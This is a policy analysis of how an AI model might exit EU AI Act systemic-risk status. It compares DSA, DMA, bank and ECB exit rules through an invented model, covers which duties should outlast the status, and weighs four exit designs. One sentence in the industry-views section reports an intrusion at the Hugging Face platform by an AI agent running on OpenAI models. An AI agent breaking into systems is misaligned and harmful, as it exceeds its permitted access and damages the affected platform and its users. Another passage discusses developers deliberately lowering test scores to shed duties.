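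The AI Act sets no such threshold, and the result depends heavily on the scale. On Epoch AI's index, where the best score rises by about 14 points a year, a model that led with 150 points would stay above 80 percent of the best score for 32 months. GPT-4 would still have qualified when GPT-5 came out, almost two and a half years after its own release. For a model to lose its designation after 7.5 months on that index, the threshold would have to be about 94.5 percent. A gap stated in points would avoid this problem because it does not depend on where the scale starts.

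The example uses only the timing from each law and assumes the model has the status from its first day. It ignores that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

### When each rule would release the model

| Rule | How it applies to the model | When the status or its duties end |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Below 80 percent | Mid-August 2025 (month 7.5) |
| DMA, on request | Request in mid-August 2025, answered as slowly as Meta's for Marketplace | Early October 2026 (month 21) |
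| G-SIB | Data from the end of 2025, list of November 2026 | 25 November 2026 (month 23) |
| DSA | A year below the line, then four months | Mid-December 2026 (month 23.5), plus the time for a decision |
| DMA, periodic review | Three years after designation | January 2028 (month 36) |
| ECB | Below the line at the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Early 2028 at the earliest (month 36 or later) |
| AI Act, designation by decision | First request in July 2025 | No date |
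| AI Act, computation alone | Still above 10^25 FLOP | Never, unless the threshold rises above 3 × 10^25 |

Three of the rules end the model's designation within about ten weeks of each other, but their delays have different causes. The DSA's waiting period is deliberate. The G-SIB delay arises because the data are almost 11 months old when the list appears, and the DMA delay arises because the Commission was slow to decide the only request it has granted.

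The DSA result changes slightly if the rule uses six-monthly averages, as it does for platforms. The best score averages 130 from July to December 2025, so the model reaches 77 percent of it. The whole half-year therefore counts as below the line, even though the model was above it for the first six weeks. The year below the line then ends on 30 June 2026, and the duties could stop at the start of November.

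The full G-SIB timetable would never have imposed any duties on this model. It has no score at the end of 2024, and by the end of 2025 it has already fallen behind. If it had been released one day earlier, it would have appeared on the November 2025 list, but the November 2026 list would have removed it before its duties started in January 2027 under the FSB timetable. The delay between listing and duties suits a bank, but it is longer than the time this model spends among the leading models.

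Even a fast designation can come after a model has stopped meeting the test. The online shop Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in the EU in June 2023, and the European Commission designated it ten months later. The Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) cites this as evidence that the DSA allows fast designation. At the same speed, the Commission would have designated the invented model in November 2025, about two and a half months after it stopped meeting the test.

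The DMA date is based on the 13.6 months the European Commission took to decide on Marketplace. The Commission had been waiting for a financial year to end, and it decided 112 days after that. Assessing benchmark scores would not require this wait. If the Commission took only 112 days over the AI model, it could release the model from its designation in early December 2025, about a year sooner than under the DSA rule.

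Early 2028 is an optimistic exit date under the ECB rule. The model's third calendar year below the threshold ends on 31 December 2027, but the ECB would normally act in its yearly review, so the change might not take effect until January 2029, four years after the model's release.

Under the AI Act, a provider that requests reassessment too early may wait longer for release from the designation. The provider can first make a request on 1 July 2025, when the best score is 120 and the model still reaches 83 percent. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 August, at 81 percent, the provider cannot ask again until 1 February 2026, even though the model falls below the line two weeks after the decision. If the Commission then needs 112 days, it will decide in late May. If the provider had waited until mid-August 2025 to make its first request, it would have had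 a decision in early December. These dates assume that the Commission agrees to reassess the model. Release from the designation would still leave the presumption based on computation in place.

Going to court would be no faster. The General Court annulled Marketplace's designation almost 33 months after the Commission adopted it, going by the dates in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026). At that pace, a judgment on the hypothetical model would come in late September 2027. The provider would probably lose anyway, because the model matched the best models on the market when it was designated.

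### Slower progress and an upgrade

If the best score rises by only 20 points a year, it takes twice as long to reach 125, so the model falls below the line after 15 months, on 1 April 2026.

In another version, progress continues at 40 points a year but the developer improves the model by 15 points on 1 November 2025, in month 10. The best score is 133 at that point, so the upgraded model reaches 86 percent of it and regains the status. The model falls below the line again when the best score passes 143.75, in early February 2026.

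| Months from release until | 40 points a year | 20 points a year | 40 points a year, with the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model falls below the line | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5, then 13 |
| DMA release on request | 21 | 29 | 27, with a new request at month 13 |
| G-SIB release | 23 | 35 | 35 |
| DSA release | 23.5 | 31 | 29 |
| DMA periodic review | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| ECB release, at the earliest | 36 | 48 | 48 |

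With slower progress, the model stays near the front for another 7.5 months. It keeps its duties for the same extra 7.5 months under the DSA rule, but for an extra 12 months under the G-SIB timetable, because it is still at 83 percent at the end of 2025 and has to wait for the next yearly reading, when it has fallen to 71 percent. Under that timetable, a model that falls below the threshold on 30 December waits about 11 months for its release, while one that does so on 1 January waits almost 23.

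The upgrade is a more serious test, because a rule with no delay would end the status in August, restore it eleven weeks later and end it again in February. The DSA rule prevents this by restarting the one-year period in February 2026, so the duties end in early June 2027.

The G-SIB rule also avoids the interruption, but only because the upgrade came before the year-end reading. The upgraded model reaches 82 percent at the end of December 2025, so it stays on the list until November 2027. If the developer had delayed the upgrade by two months, to 2 January, the December reading would have been 71 percent, the November 2026 list would have removed the model, and the developer would have avoided a year of duties.

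Waiting periods make more sense for platforms than for AI models. A platform can regain users, and a bank's assets can grow again. An unchanged AI model that has fallen below the threshold is very unlikely to rise above it again, because the threshold depends on the best score on the market, which almost never falls. For AI models, a waiting period therefore protects only against upgrades and measurement errors, and neither requires a full year.

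A three-month wait would have been enough in the example, because the upgrade came eleven weeks after the model fell below the threshold. The model would then have lost its status in early May 2026, 13 months earlier than under the DSA rule. Without the upgrade, it would have lost the status in mid-November 2025. The wait would also have allowed for a moderate measurement error, since the model's share of the best score falls from 80 to 75 percent in the first two and a half months after it crosses the threshold. But if the upgrade had come six months after the fall, the model would have lost its status and then regained it.

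The rule could instead set separate levels for entry and exit, with entry at 80 percent and exit at 70. The model's share never falls below 75 percent before the upgrade, so its status would not be interrupted. The status would end in August 2026, or in late January 2026 if the developer never upgraded the model. This approach needs no waiting period, and it releases a model that is falling behind quickly sooner than one that is falling behind slowly.

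### The cost of releasing too early or too late

A rule that waits longer before ending a model's duties is less likely to end them for a model that is still dangerous, but more likely to keep them on a harmless one. Whether the longer wait is worthwhile depends on how serious each mistake is.

Meta's experience gives some idea of the second cost. Because Marketplace was on the list, Meta had to build versions of Facebook that let people use the social network and Marketplace separately. Wolters Kluwer reports Meta's complaint that it had invested massively within a year for a service that the Commission then took off the list. Meta has an interest in making the sum sound large, and it chose to remove the business users, but it did have to do work that later became unnecessary.

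For an AI model, the comparison can be written as a simple condition. The duties are worth keeping for another month if:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model is still dangerous, H is the harm that a month of duties would prevent if the model is dangerous, and C is the combined monthly cost of the duties to the provider and the regulator. If C is €500,000 and H is €10 million, the duties are worth keeping as long as p is above 5 percent.

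The length of the wait depends on how quickly that probability falls. Suppose it is 20 percent on the day the model drops below the line and halves every six months, perhaps because defences improve. It reaches 5 percent after a year, so a year is the right wait. With other values for the harm, the answer changes:

| Harm prevented per month if the model is dangerous | Probability at which the duties stop being worth their cost | Right wait after the fall |
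|---|---|---|
| €2.5 million | 20% | None |
| €10 million | 5% | 12 months |
| €40 million | 1.25% | 24 months |
| €160 million | 0.31% | 36 months |

These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Multiplying the harm by four adds only one year to the wait. A three-year rule like the ECB's would be right if a month of duties on a dangerous model prevented harm 320 times as great as the burden it imposed. That ratio isn't absurd for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be for one whose worst fault was bad legal advice.

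Small errors in the length of the wait cost little. With harm of €10 million a month, keeping the duties for the ideal 12 months prevents about €13 million of expected harm and costs €6 million, a net gain of €7 million. The DSA rule keeps the duties for 16 months after the model falls below the line, and still yields a net gain of about €6.6 million. But the costs keep growing while the benefits level off. After about 34 months, the duties have cost as much as the harm they prevented, and beyond that it would have been better to lift them on the day the model fell behind. If the status depends on computation alone, it never ends, so the duties continue past that point.

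The calculation assumes that the probability of danger falls with time, but the model's rank does not guarantee this. The invented model is as capable three years later as on the day of its release. If the probability of danger stays at 20 percent and the harm at €10 million a month, the duties prevent €2 million of expected harm every month at a cost of €500,000. A rule that lifts the duties because of the model's rank is then wrong, however long the waiting period.

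Rank still matters somewhat for H, because duties on an old model prevent less harm once attackers can use newer models that are just as dangerous. A single overall score cannot show whether attackers can use such models.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the scores. In practice, the best score depends on which models developers release and submit for testing. If a leading company keeps its strongest model for internal use, the best recorded score is lower, so older models keep the status longer. A company that releases a much stronger model can push its own older models below the threshold on the same day.

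### How the rules compare

The ratings below are for a model whose status depends on its rank. For workload, "good" means that the rule creates little work.

| Rule | Speed | Stability | Workload | Resistance to manipulation | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| G-SIB | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair |
| DMA, on request | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
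| DMA, periodic review | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
| ECB | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| AI Act, designation by decision | Unknown | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| AI Act, computation alone | None | Good | Good | Good | Good |

Computation alone is the worst exit rule because it never releases the model. It still gets the most good ratings, so the ratings cannot simply be added up. The rule's good rating for certainty assumes that the courts would read the AI Act as keeping a model in the regime permanently, a question they have not decided.

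The DMA's rule on requests might deserve a higher rating for speed, because it has no built-in delay and a determined Commission could end a model's designation within weeks. But the Commission could also take three years, and the one known case took more than a year.

For the authority's workload, the main difference between the rules is whether it handles models one by one. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers on safety and security from more than 30 AI companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If each had two ageing models, there would be more than 60. Under the AI Act's reassessment procedure, each provider of a designated model could submit its own evidence and benchmarks, and try again six months after a refusal. By comparison, the European Commission reported that it had adopted 25 designation decisions and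 one termination under the DSA by November 2025.

A yearly review would need much less work per model. Once the authority has the best score, it can divide every model's score by it to get that model's share, and decide all 60 cases from one table. If it published the scores, as the Basel Committee does with its data on banks, outsiders could check the results. The difficult part is producing scores that everyone accepts, but a procedure based on individual requests needs those too.

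A developer gains most from manipulating a test when a single result counts for a whole year. In the version with slower progress, the model reaches 83 percent of the best score at the end of 2025. If its developer made it underperform by five points in the December test, it would score 95 against a best of 120, or 79 percent. Under the G-SIB timetable, it would then leave the list in November 2026 instead of November 2027.

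The same manipulation works under the ECB rule, even though that rule requires three readings. The readings at the end of 2026 and 2027 would be below the threshold anyway, so the developer has to manipulate only the first one to gain a full year. Requiring three readings protects better against a subject that hovers around the threshold than against one that steadily falls behind.

Under the DSA rule, the same five points would bring the release forward by less than four months, and the developer would have to keep the scores down in every test during that time. Under the DMA and the AI Act, the Commission can reject evidence it does not trust. This protects against crude manipulation but adds work. Computation is the hardest measure to manipulate after the fact because it cannot fall.

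The DSA's legal certainty would partly disappear if the rule applied to AI models. The threshold for platforms is stable because it would change only if the EU's population changed by about 22 million, and by October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the European Commission. In the example, by contrast, the score a model needs rises from 80 to 112 in the first year. On release day, a developer that expects progress of 20 to 40 points a year can predict only that the duties will end between December 2026 and August 2027.

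Under the DSA rule, most of this uncertainty ends on the day the model falls below the threshold. A developer that does not upgrade the model can then count the months until the designation ends, because nothing its competitors do can bring the model back above the threshold. Under the AI Act's reassessment procedure, the developer still does not know whether the Commission will consider its request or when it will answer.

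## Which duties could end and which should outlast the status

An exit rule normally ends all the extra duties at once. This is convenient, but the duties serve different purposes, and only some of those purposes become less important as a model ages. Retesting an unchanged model every few months soon stops producing new information, but a report that the model contributed to a death is as useful in the model's fourth year as in its first.

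### What systemic-risk status requires

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. According to Arab48, the evaluation includes adversarial testing, organised attempts to find weaknesses in the model and ways to misuse it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content as duties for every general-purpose model. These three duties would in most cases continue after a model lost systemic-risk status.

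*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives the practical detail in its safety and security chapter. Before releasing a model, a signatory has to identify the model's systemic risks, test for them and decide whether they are acceptable. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

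After release, the signatory monitors the model and runs lighter tests at set trigger points. It must repeat the full assessment if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as an incident, access to new tools or more computation at run time. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months, unless the model has not changed since the last update.

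### How the Code treats older models

The Code has no rule for what happens when a model loses its systemic-risk status. Its safety chapter applies only to models with that status, so most of the Code's commitments would presumably lapse. The Code does relax some duties for models that still have the status.

Suppose a provider releases model A in 2025 and a stronger model B in 2026. Once model B has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, it can serve as a "safe reference model". Model A then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. It must score no higher than model B on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The provider must not foresee a materially different way for model A to cause harm. Model A must also have no known feature that makes it materially riskier than model B. Even a much weaker model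 can fail the last condition, for example if its safeguards are older and easier to bypass.

If A qualifies for a particular risk, its provider no longer needs outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give independent researchers free access to the model. If A qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates stop too. The provider must still maintain safeguards, report incidents and protect the model's parameters. If B later stops counting as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or resume the full duties for A.

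This works as a lighter tier for ageing models, but it depends far more on the provider's other models than on the market. A provider must know the reference model about as well as its own, which normally rules out a competitor's closed model. A company that has stopped building frontier models can therefore rarely use this relief, even if its one remaining model is the most outdated on sale.

Such a company would also gain most from losing the status. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a provider can develop some measures once, including governance measures such as assigning responsibility for risk, and apply them to all its models. A provider that has to maintain these measures for three new models therefore saves little when one old model is removed from the regime.

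### Which reasons fade with age

Evaluation loses its value faster than the other duties. If a provider tested an unchanged model properly in 2025, the same tests will give much the same results in 2026. They also take a long time, as the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. New information comes mainly from new circumstances, such as better tools or testing methods, which already trigger a new assessment under the Code. The routine tests could therefore end once a model has clearly fallen behind newer ones, while the triggers stay in force for as long as it is on sale.

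Many providers filter a model's inputs and outputs and train the model to refuse certain requests. If a provider could remove these safeguards on the day the status ended, the old model would become more dangerous than it had ever been. The duty to keep them should end only if people can already get an equally capable model without safeguards, so that removing them from the old one adds little danger.

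Incident reporting takes little work until something goes wrong. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An old model built into hundreds of products can still be involved in any of these, and its provider may be the only one with the relevant logs, so the duty should last as long as anyone uses the model.

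The duty to keep records should also outlast the status. The code of practice by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten years after release. Without these records, the AI Office could hardly investigate breaches from the time when the duties applied. The Commission is doing this kind of investigation with Stripchat's old risk assessments.

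Security is the only duty for which the Code has something like an exit test. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is freely available. According to Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models take about six months to overtake the best closed ones. The security duty could therefore end for a leading model about six months after release if its provider never updated it, long before any exit rule from the other regimes would apply.

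The test has a weakness, because the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare. A closed model may be worse overall than a downloadable one but better at helping someone design a pathogen, and would then still be worth stealing. It would be safer to end the security duty only when a downloadable model is at least as good at every dangerous task.

### Withdrawn models and published weights

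Under the Code, post-market monitoring ends when the provider retires a model from the market. Unless a better model is already free to download, the security duty lasts until the provider securely deletes or publishes the parameters. This makes sense because a thief can still run a stolen copy of a retired model.

The AI Act does not specify whether withdrawal ends systemic-risk status. The European Commission treats a model's development, availability and use as parts of one lifecycle, so a model probably remains in the regime if its provider withdraws it but still uses it internally. If nobody uses the model, there is nothing to filter and little to test. The provider should still protect the parameters, report any harm from the period of sale that is discovered later, and repeat the full assessment if it puts the model back on the market.

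The Code lists recall among the measures for a model whose risks are unacceptable, but a provider cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can stop offering new copies, but it cannot filter what those people do with the model or make them install a safer version. The assessment before publication therefore matters much more than what the provider does afterwards.

The provider can still do useful work later, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, which the Code gives as examples of monitoring. It can also retest the model when better tools appear and warn others about the results. But the AI Office or an outside laboratory could do this work equally well because they can download the model too, so it is easier to justify releasing the provider from routine testing.

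The Act exempts some open-source models from the duty to maintain technical documentation, but not while they have systemic-risk status. If such a model lost the status, its provider could therefore stop updating the documentation, even though companies might still be building products on the model.

The biggest danger may be that a provider publishes the weights of a closed model after the model has lost its systemic-risk status, perhaps because it no longer earns enough to keep private. While a model has the status, publication would normally require a new assessment first, because it changes what people can do with the model. Article 55 does not require one after the status has ended. Release from the status should therefore lapse if the provider intends to publish the weights. This could be modelled on an existing rule, under which a provider whose objection the Commission has accepted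 must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

| Duty | Model still on sale | Withdrawn model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine evaluation | Could end once the model has clearly fallen behind | Could end at withdrawal | Could end, since others can test the model |
| New assessment after a major change | Keep | Keep, in case the model returns | Keep for the provider's own new versions |
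| Safeguards | Keep, unless equally dangerous models are freely available | Needed only for internal use | The provider cannot enforce them on copies |
| Incident reporting | Keep | Keep for harm from the period of sale | Keep for incidents the provider learns of |
| Security of the weights | Keep until a free model matches each dangerous ability | The same, or until deletion | Ends at publication |
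| Records | Keep | Keep | Keep |

### Four designs for an exit rule

The following designs are extrapolations from how other EU regimes end a designation. None is in the AI Act, and none appears to be an official proposal.

The status could expire after a fixed term, say two years, unless the Commission renewed it. In telecoms law, the nearest precedent, a regulator must analyse the market again within five years and justify keeping an operator's duties. A fixed term would solve the AI Act's worst problem, which is that an outdated model keeps its status if the Commission does nothing. Providers would know the expiry date in advance, and the Commission would have to explain why the duties should still apply to an old model.

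But under this design, a dangerous model could leave the regime because the Commission lacked the staff to renew its designation in time. If 30 companies each had two models, a two-year term would require a renewal decision about every 12 days. The Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). It could reduce the work by renewing models in groups, though a court might want separate reasons for each. The term would also have to restart after a major upgrade. Otherwise, a designation could lapse after two years even if the provider had kept improving the model from the same original training run.

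A second possibility is to adapt the DSA's rule so that the status ends once a model has spent a set period below a capability threshold that moves with the best models. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than any other design. It would also give providers a right to be released from the status, because the Commission would have to act once the period was over. As in the invented example, three months would probably be long enough.

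The objection is that a model can fall in rank and still be dangerous. Supporters could answer that the legislators chose a relative test, and that the Commission can still designate a dangerous model under Annex XIII. This answer is only partly convincing, because designation under Annex XIII depends on whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That makes it an awkward basis for keeping an old model designated when it is dangerous but no longer advanced.

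One option, modelled on the regime for global banks, is an annual ranking with tiers of duties. The most capable models would carry all the duties, the next tier fewer, and the oldest models perhaps only incident reporting. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the Act for sorting general-purpose models into just two groups, with or without systemic risk, which in his view abandons the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk. Tiers would address this criticism. They would also reduce the harm from mistakes, because a model moved down too early would keep some of its duties.

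The Code already makes duties somewhat proportionate by treating similarly safe models and smaller companies more lightly. Carey's complaint still has force because he also objects that the Act leaves key decisions about risk to private companies, and under the Code the provider decides whether its model qualifies as similarly safe. An official ranking would let public authorities make that decision. A single yearly reading of the ranking would be slow and easy to manipulate, but two or three a year on unannounced dates would help.

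The fourth design is repeal on request, as under the DMA, but with a binding deadline for the Commission's answer. It needs no agreed benchmark, because each provider would present the evidence relevant to its model, including evidence about particular dangers. The provider would also get a decision it could challenge in court. Today, a provider that has only notified its model cannot get such a decision.

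Relying on requests favours companies with large legal departments and lets the provider choose what to submit. The Commission could require a standard set of tests and publish a summary of each request, so that researchers and companies that use the model could comment. Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the Commission misses the deadline. It would be better to treat silence as a refusal that the provider can challenge in court, because if silence counted as approval, a dangerous model could lose its designation without being examined, as it could under a fixed term.

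### Combining the designs

The moving line is good at identifying models that have fallen behind but cannot show whether they are still dangerous. A request procedure can examine the danger but creates too much work if every provider can use it at any time. The two could therefore work in sequence:

1. A provider may apply once its model has been below the line for three months.
2. The Commission has four months to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
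3. If the model has fallen behind but can still do serious harm, only the routine evaluations and six-monthly reports end.
4. If equally capable models are freely available for each dangerous task, the safeguards and security duties end too.
5. Incident reporting and record-keeping continue in either case, and the provider must notify the Commission before it upgrades the model, gives it powerful new tools or publishes its weights.

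The Commission would also check once a year for models whose providers had not applied. For the invented model, this procedure would lift the routine duties in mid-March 2026, seven months after the model fell below the line. The DSA rule would take 16 months, because the model would have to stay below the line for a year and the duties would end four months later. The EU is only beginning to develop the tests that would determine whether the safeguards could end along with the routine duties, so at first many models would probably stop at the third step.

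Some of this is possible without changing the Act:

| Design | Guidelines or Code | Delegated act | New legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | A promise to review each model by a certain date | Nothing | Automatic expiry |
| Moving capability line | An explanation of how the Commission compares models | The line itself, as a new benchmark or indicator | A waiting period and a duty to end the status |
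| Ranking with tiers | Lighter measures for weaker models | The indicators for the ranking | Different legal duties for each tier |
| Request with a deadline | Acceptance of late requests and a target date for answers | Nothing | A right to apply and a binding deadline |

Article 52(4) also lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts. The Commission could add a criterion on whether equally capable models are available to download, and apply it when reassessing a designated model. This would not help providers whose models have the status because of their training computation, since Article 52(5) does not cover them.

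Changing the Code would be quicker than amending the Act, but the Code only helps a provider show that it complies with Article 55 and cannot remove the duties. Some providers also remain outside it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code and X has signed the safety chapter, but Meta has not signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Providers outside the Code have to explain to the AI Office how they intend to comply by other means, and could ask it for similar relief.

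### Who has argued for what

The public debate in 2025 and 2026 seems to have been mostly about which models the rules should cover and how firmly the Commission should enforce them. Few arguments deal directly with how a model should lose its designation, though several have implications for it.

In October 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments and pointed out that its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, Arab48 reports. Lifecycle coverage addresses the concern that dangerous models might escape the rules after release, but not the concern that harmless models might remain under them indefinitely. Virkkunen also said that the Commission draws on the recommendations of its scientific panel, which appears not to have taken a public position on ending the status.

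Experts and EU governments have pressed for a new computation threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one by April. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of whether adaptable rules are compatible with legal predictability. A higher threshold would release many old models at once, but each change disrupts the plans of companies that relied on the previous figure. The forecasters Kumar and Manning studied a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. This would avoid repeated amendments, but companies would find it harder to predict because it would depend on what their largest competitor did next.

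Civil-society groups have concentrated on enforcement. Shortly before the Commission gained its power to fine providers in August 2026, researchers and organisations including SaferAI urged it in an open letter to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. That advice gives some support to an exit rule, because supervising outdated models leaves the AI Office less time for new ones. But an old model can also cause a major incident, so the advice is a stronger reason to end routine paperwork than to end safeguards.

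The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Unless models can leave the regime, that description will become less accurate every year.

Industry views differ. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained in July 2026 that Europe had responded with silence to an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent running on two OpenAI models. Small companies often build on other firms' models, so they have reason to want the largest providers supervised. They might also benefit if old models cost less to maintain and stayed on sale longer.

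### California's yearly review

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also has no exit procedure for individual models, but it sets dates for reviewing its definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of the obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

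A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the resulting tiers. Large developers must publish a transparency report for each model and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that reach only the computation threshold publish a simpler report.

A developer can leave the upper tier of California's frontier AI law when its revenue falls, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. The lower tier has the same defect as the AI Act, because it depends on a past act that the developer cannot undo. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition of a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".

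California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions in SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Only the state legislature can amend them. The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act but has no deadline for considering a change. It could follow California's timetable by promising in its guidelines to publish a yearly assessment of the threshold, with reasons if it leaves the figure at 10^25.
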